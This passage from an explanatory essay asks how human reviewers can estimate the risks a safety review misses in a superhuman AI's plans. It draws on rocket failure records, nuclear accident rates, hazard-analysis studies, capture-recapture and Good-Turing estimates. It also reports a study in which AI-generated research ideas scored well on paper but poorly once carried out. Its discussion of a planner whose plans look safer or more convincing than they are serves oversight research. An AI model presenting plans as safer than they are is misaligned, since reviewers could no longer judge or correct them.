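Engineers can correct an underappreciated risk by studying it more closely, for example by checking how much damage foam does at flight speeds, but they need a wider search to find an unknown risk. A margin is attractive because it could cover both kinds of risk without anyone having to know which is present.

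### What happened on early launches

Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 families of rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times, and their first five launches, 75 in total, included 21 failures, or 28 percent. Across all 19 families, 251 of 3,665 launches failed, or about 7 percent, so the early launches failed about four times as often as launches overall. The danger lasted beyond the first launch, since 5 of the 19 first launches failed, about the same rate as for the first five.

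These figures don't directly measure what reviewers missed, because a young rocket also has known weaknesses that engineers later improve. To separate the two, the NASA study tracked how particular rockets' failure rates fell over time. It attributed a steep early fall to engineers finding and fixing hidden problems, and a gentler decline afterwards to improvements in the known ones. At the start, the total risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, and about 3 times for the American Atlas.

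For another American rocket, Delta, the two were about equal. Engineers had developed Delta from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the components that proved unreliable. Delta's designers therefore started with a record of failures, which reviewers of an unprecedented plan lack.

The Shuttle had too few accidents for this method. *Shuttle Risk Progression* instead worked backwards from a risk model made after the Columbia accident to estimate how dangerous each flight had been. Benjamin and colleagues then recalculated the risk without what people had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. For the first flight, the estimated risk of losing the crew was 1 in 12 with that knowledge and 1 in 42 without it, a factor of 3.5. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the factor was about 5.

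Predictions made at the time varied much more. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which was too low by a factor of at least 80 if 1 in 12 is right. A year later another analyst, who relied more on data, estimated about 1 in 35. The factor of five describes the error of a detailed model that nobody had built before Challenger.

The Shuttle's 24 early successes were only weak evidence for the lower estimates of its risk. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 12 percent. At 1 in 42, it was 56 percent.

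A new danger can also appear in a system with a long record. After more than 80 Shuttle flights, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank because of a government directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent.

### Core melts and other evidence

For nuclear power, analysts predicted the accident rate in advance. The 1975 study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

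Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate, though. The data fit almost any rate from 1 in 1,700 reactor-years to 1 in 24,000. The prediction was still probably too low, because if it had been right, the chance of three or more accidents by then was about 4 percent. It was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl was Soviet. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as a known risk, which leaves one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years from causes the analysts had modelled. That is close to what the analysts predicted, but other people would say the risk at Fukushima was underappreciated, and one accident is too few to show whether the prediction was right.

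Records from other equipment point to similar factors. Some early hydro-mechanical devices failed 12 times as often as mature ones, and some US Army equipment 6 times as often. The NASA study assumes that better technology accounts for a factor of two in each case, which leaves factors of 6 and 3. That assumption comes from the Shuttle, so the adjusted factors are not fully independent of the Shuttle evidence.

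Most of the rocket programmes also had no full risk model, so their "known risk" is inferred from later flights, not predicted by a review. Other ways of calculating the early failure rates gave significantly higher or lower results. It seems safe to conclude that good models of complex new systems often miss more risk than they include, but the evidence for a factor of exactly five is much weaker.

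### Applying a margin

Engineers multiply the modelled risk by a factor that depends on the system and on how its managers work, then compare the result with the highest risk they will accept.

Suppose a thorough model puts the water-storage plan's chance of cutting off a large town at 1 in 500 each year, and the regulator will accept no more than 1 in 150. The plan passes easily on the modelled risk alone, but multiplying that risk by five raises it to 1 in 100, and the plan fails. To pass with the factor of five applied, its modelled risk would have to be 1 in 750 or less.

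The factor comes from a set of guidelines, shown here in shortened form with the result for the water network.

| Conditions | Factor | Main evidence | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 1 | Rockets after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
| New system, but no significantly new technology, combination or scale; little time pressure; safety before cost | 2 | Delta | 1 in 250 |
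| Something significantly new, with moderate time pressure and cost at least equal to safety, or with more time pressure but safety first | 3 | Atlas | 1 in 167 |
| Something significantly new, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least equal to safety | 5 | Shuttle | 1 in 100 |
| Something well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, and safety well behind cost or schedule | Up to 10 | Soyuz and Molniya | 1 in 50 |

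The water plan passes with a factor of three and fails with a factor of five. Its technology could be the same in both cases, so the decision may depend on whether the regulator believes that the company puts safety before cost, which most companies would say they do. Benjamin and colleagues describe the factors as indicating typical margins rather than as fixed rules, so a regulator could reasonably choose a different factor.

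A margin also can't make up for a careless risk model. The guidelines are meant for a full model whose results agree with experience of similar systems. Boeing's estimate for the 787's batteries was too low by a factor of nearly 400, so a margin of a factor of five would have covered little of the error.

Within those limits, a margin corrects an obvious mistake, because leaving it out of a safety model amounts to assuming that the missing risks are negligible. Project managers routinely keep a reserve for unexpected costs or extra weight. In 2014, NASA's safety advisers asked for a margin for the agency's new Moon rocket and crew capsule. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024) still adds unknown and underappreciated risks to the sum of the individual ones.

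### Whether superhuman plans belong to the same class

The factor of five is itself a precedent drawn from new, complex systems that people designed, so it is evidence about a superhuman AI's plan only if the plan belongs in that reference class.

Even people who forecast rocket failures disagree about which past flights to use as a reference class. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 first or second flights of new rockets by experienced developers, or about 1 in 10. Their count treated existing rockets with a major change, such as a new engine, as new. The Space Review reported failures on 33 percent of first launches by experienced companies and 73 percent of those by novices. In 2000 the FAA, which licenses American commercial launches, proposed assuming a 31 percent chance of failure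 for each of a rocket's first 15 flights, a method it later called rigid.

Until March 2026, *14 C.F.R. § 417.224* required failure probability estimates for rockets with fewer than two flights to account for earlier rockets "developed and launched in similar circumstances". There is no large set of comparable superhuman plans, so a reviewer would have to decide which human projects are similar enough.

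New human designs are arguably a reasonable reference class, because a superhuman planner would probably arrange known parts in new ways, as rocket engineers do. The conditions that raise NASA's factor, such as complicated connections between subsystems and a scale beyond past experience, would also apply to the water network, no matter who designed it.

Reviewers can also lower their estimate of a new design's risk if some of its parts have worked elsewhere. Cross and Vesely estimate the risk of a hypothetical rocket from the record of each kind of part. If every part is new, the estimated chance of failure on the first flight is 13.4 percent. If the solid motors, upper-stage engines and most of the steering equipment have already worked on other rockets, it falls to about 9 percent. Reviewers could likewise treat the water network's pumps as proven and its scheduler as new. But this method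 assigns every past failure to a part, so it has no separate allowance for how 60 stations affect one another. Its designers also warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen.

The case against using the human class is that a superhuman planner might change the ratio between known and missing risks. Suppose a human plan has a known risk of 1 in 500 and a missing risk four times as large, for a total of 1 in 100. A better planner cuts the known risk to a tenth, because it can read every failure record, but only halves the missing risk. The plan is safer, with a total risk of about 1 in 240, but that total is now 21 times the known risk instead of 5 times. A reviewer who still multiplied the known risk by five would get 1 in 1,000, about four times too low.

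Benjamin and colleagues expect the ratio to be more stable than this because a fix for a known danger often protects against others. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts photographed the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs would also show damage from meteoroids. They accept that a narrow fix does not protect against other dangers. A fixed margin would therefore work worst for a planner that removes known dangers one by one without adding general slack. Reviewers could look for this by asking whether each safeguard would also help against faults other than the known ones.

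The rocket data also come from systems that people could fly repeatedly and repair. The total risk took about 40 flights to halve. Cross and Vesely estimate that a new rocket's chance of failure falls from 1 in 7 before its first flight to 1 in 14 after one success and 1 in 75 after ten. A national tax reform might be tried only once. Multiplying its modelled risk by five could give a regulator reason to refuse it, but if the reform went ahead, people would have little chance to learn from it and correct it.

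### Two reviews of the same clinic

A margin borrowed from rockets covers whatever the review missed, but it doesn't measure how good the review was. One way to test a review is to have a second team review the same design independently, then compare the problems each team lists.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, did this at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each made up of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, examined the same process on the same day. One group spent two hours using SWIFT, the what-if method. The other spent six hours, including lunch, using a version of FMEA for health care.

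| | What-if group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

Fewer than half of the risks on each list had even a partial match on the other. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that deserved further work. None of these had a full match on the other list, and 7, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. The groups differed in method, time and people, so the study can't show which of those differences explains the mismatch. Still, at least one of the reviews, and probably both, missed a great deal.

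Both groups also missed some of the same problems. Earlier investigations at the service had found serious problems in communication with family doctors, but these were largely absent from the new lists. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram that both groups worked from, which covered only the steps under the service's direct control. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

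### Failures that the hospital had already recorded

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared reviewers' lists of possible failures with real incidents. Two teams, at two hospitals in the same English trust, had each used FMEA to examine how staff gave two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' database had recorded 22 relevant incidents over three years, and 13 (59 percent) were of kinds the teams had listed.

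Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common failure in the database, yet neither team had listed it. A consultant who read the analysis afterwards noticed that it also left out checking for allergies. Novelty can't explain these omissions, because hospitals have given antibiotics for decades.

The 59 percent figure is rough. It comes from only 22 incidents, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 36 to 79 percent, and hospital staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Other work gives figures in the same broad range. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, cites experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

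In the earlier example, three schemes in ten contained a serious flaw. If a review that catches 59 percent of such flaws finds none, the chance that one remains is about 15 percent. This is only an illustration, since a missed dose is very different from a flaw in a water network. But the hospital teams could have found the missed doses in their own database, while reviewers of an unprecedented plan would make ordinary oversights too and would have no such database to check.

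### Estimating what neither team listed

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many items both lists missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a third of the new batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the population.

If two groups find N₁ and N₂ risks, with N₁₂ on both lists, the estimated total is N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂. If each partial match at the London clinic counts as half, the lists share about 23 risks, so the estimate is 61 × 72 / 23, or 191. Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted formula and got 190. Together the lists contained about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group wrote down.

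If all 190 risks were equally dangerous, the true total risk would be about 1.7 times the listed total, well below NASA's factor of five. The two figures come from very different fields, and NASA's factor also covers known dangers that people underrate, which counting listed risks can't detect.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a plan has 100 obvious hazards, which each team has an 80 percent chance of finding, and 100 obscure ones, which each team has a 10 percent chance of finding. Each team will list about 90 hazards, and about 65 will be on both lists, so together they will find about 115. The formula estimates a total of about 125, so the reviewers will think they have missed about 10 hazards when they have missed about 85.

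A shared blind spot has a more extreme effect. If neither team can find a hazard, it affects neither their lists nor the overlap, so the formula leaves it out completely. The estimate of 190 for the clinic therefore can't include the problems outside the diagram that both groups used. (The estimate could also be too high in one respect. The people who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first, and counting two descriptions of one risk as different reduces the overlap.)

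A large overlap can therefore be misleading. Caseley and colleagues compared two companies competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Halfway through the assessment, the companies had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common, which gave an estimated total of 67.5. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then 46.9, and the companies had found 46.

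The two teams' lists may have agreed because the teams had found nearly everything, or because both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Relying on the same methods and experience may do little harm when the equipment is familiar. But with an unprecedented plan, two teams trained on the same past accidents could produce almost identical lists and miss the same new danger.

The companies also gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards that both had listed, and for two hazards one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between their designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the largest gaps. Where the design doesn't explain a gap, comparing the ratings could help reviewers find underappreciated risks, which the capture-recapture estimate can't do.

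So the estimate is better evidence that reviewers have missed a lot than that they have missed little. Reviewers should keep looking if two competent teams share only a quarter of their findings. If the teams share nearly all of them, a third team with a different background and its own diagram would be a better test than another calculation.

### Good-Turing and the wait for a first failure

Once a system is running, its failures give another estimate. During the Second World War, the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how likely the next example of something is to be of a kind nobody has seen. The probability is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of examples seen.

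Suppose the water network has had 50 faults under the new schedule. Some kinds have happened repeatedly, but 12 have happened only once. The chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is then about 12/50, or 24 percent, because many one-off faults suggest that many other rare kinds have yet to occur. If only 2 of 200 faults were one of a kind, the chance would be about 1 percent.

Before the first failure there are no kinds and no examples, so the formula gives 0/0. Counting each trouble-free day as an example doesn't help, because after 100 such days the formula gives 0/100, which would mean that no new failure could happen. From those 100 days, an engineer could conclude only that the daily chance of a failure is probably below about 3 percent, the usual 95 percent limit. Before the plan starts, there are no days of operation from which to calculate even that limit.

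The company could learn sooner by counting small anomalies, such as unexpected pressure changes or late sensor readings. Fifty of these from a trial at six stations would show whether engineers were still meeting new kinds. But the estimate applies only to the conditions of the trial, and it counts a harmless alarm the same as a burst main. The company could learn that most small surprises are over and still know very little about a rare disaster that can occur only with all 60 stations.

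### Research ideas before and after people tried them

None of these estimates comes from plans made by AI. The closest large test is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated research ideas above those from human experts. The new paper tested whether the AI ideas still looked better after people had carried them out.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 43 people an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Nineteen got ideas from human experts, and 24 got ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. They carried out the ideas without knowing the source, spending 103 hours each on average, and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

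| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The overall score fell by 2.0 points for the AI ideas and 0.6 for the human ideas. The human ideas ended with a higher overall score, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study gives good evidence that reviewers overrated these AI ideas on paper, but much weaker evidence that the ideas were worse than the human ones.

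Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method beat a simpler one. They also noticed weaknesses that a reviewer could in principle have seen in the proposal, such as heavy computing requirements or a missing comparison. In most cases, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

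Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain only a little of the drop. Six of the AI ideas included studies with human judges, but the people carrying out those ideas used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The researchers dropped one other project because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing much of the method.

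This is direct evidence that AI plans can look better to expert reviewers than they turn out to be, but it has limits. A disappointing experiment is much less serious than a burst water main, and the outcome was still measured by reviewers' ratings. The model was also far weaker than current ones, let alone a superhuman planner. A better planner might propose ideas that really work, or it might make weak ideas sound more convincing.

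The way the AI system chose its ideas could explain part of the gap. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The winners probably included ideas that ranked higher than they deserved, like the best-scoring of the 1,000 pumping schedules. Reviewers should therefore expect a superhuman planner's chosen schedule to do worse in practice than on paper. A trial at six stations would reveal some of the difference before the company commits the other 54.
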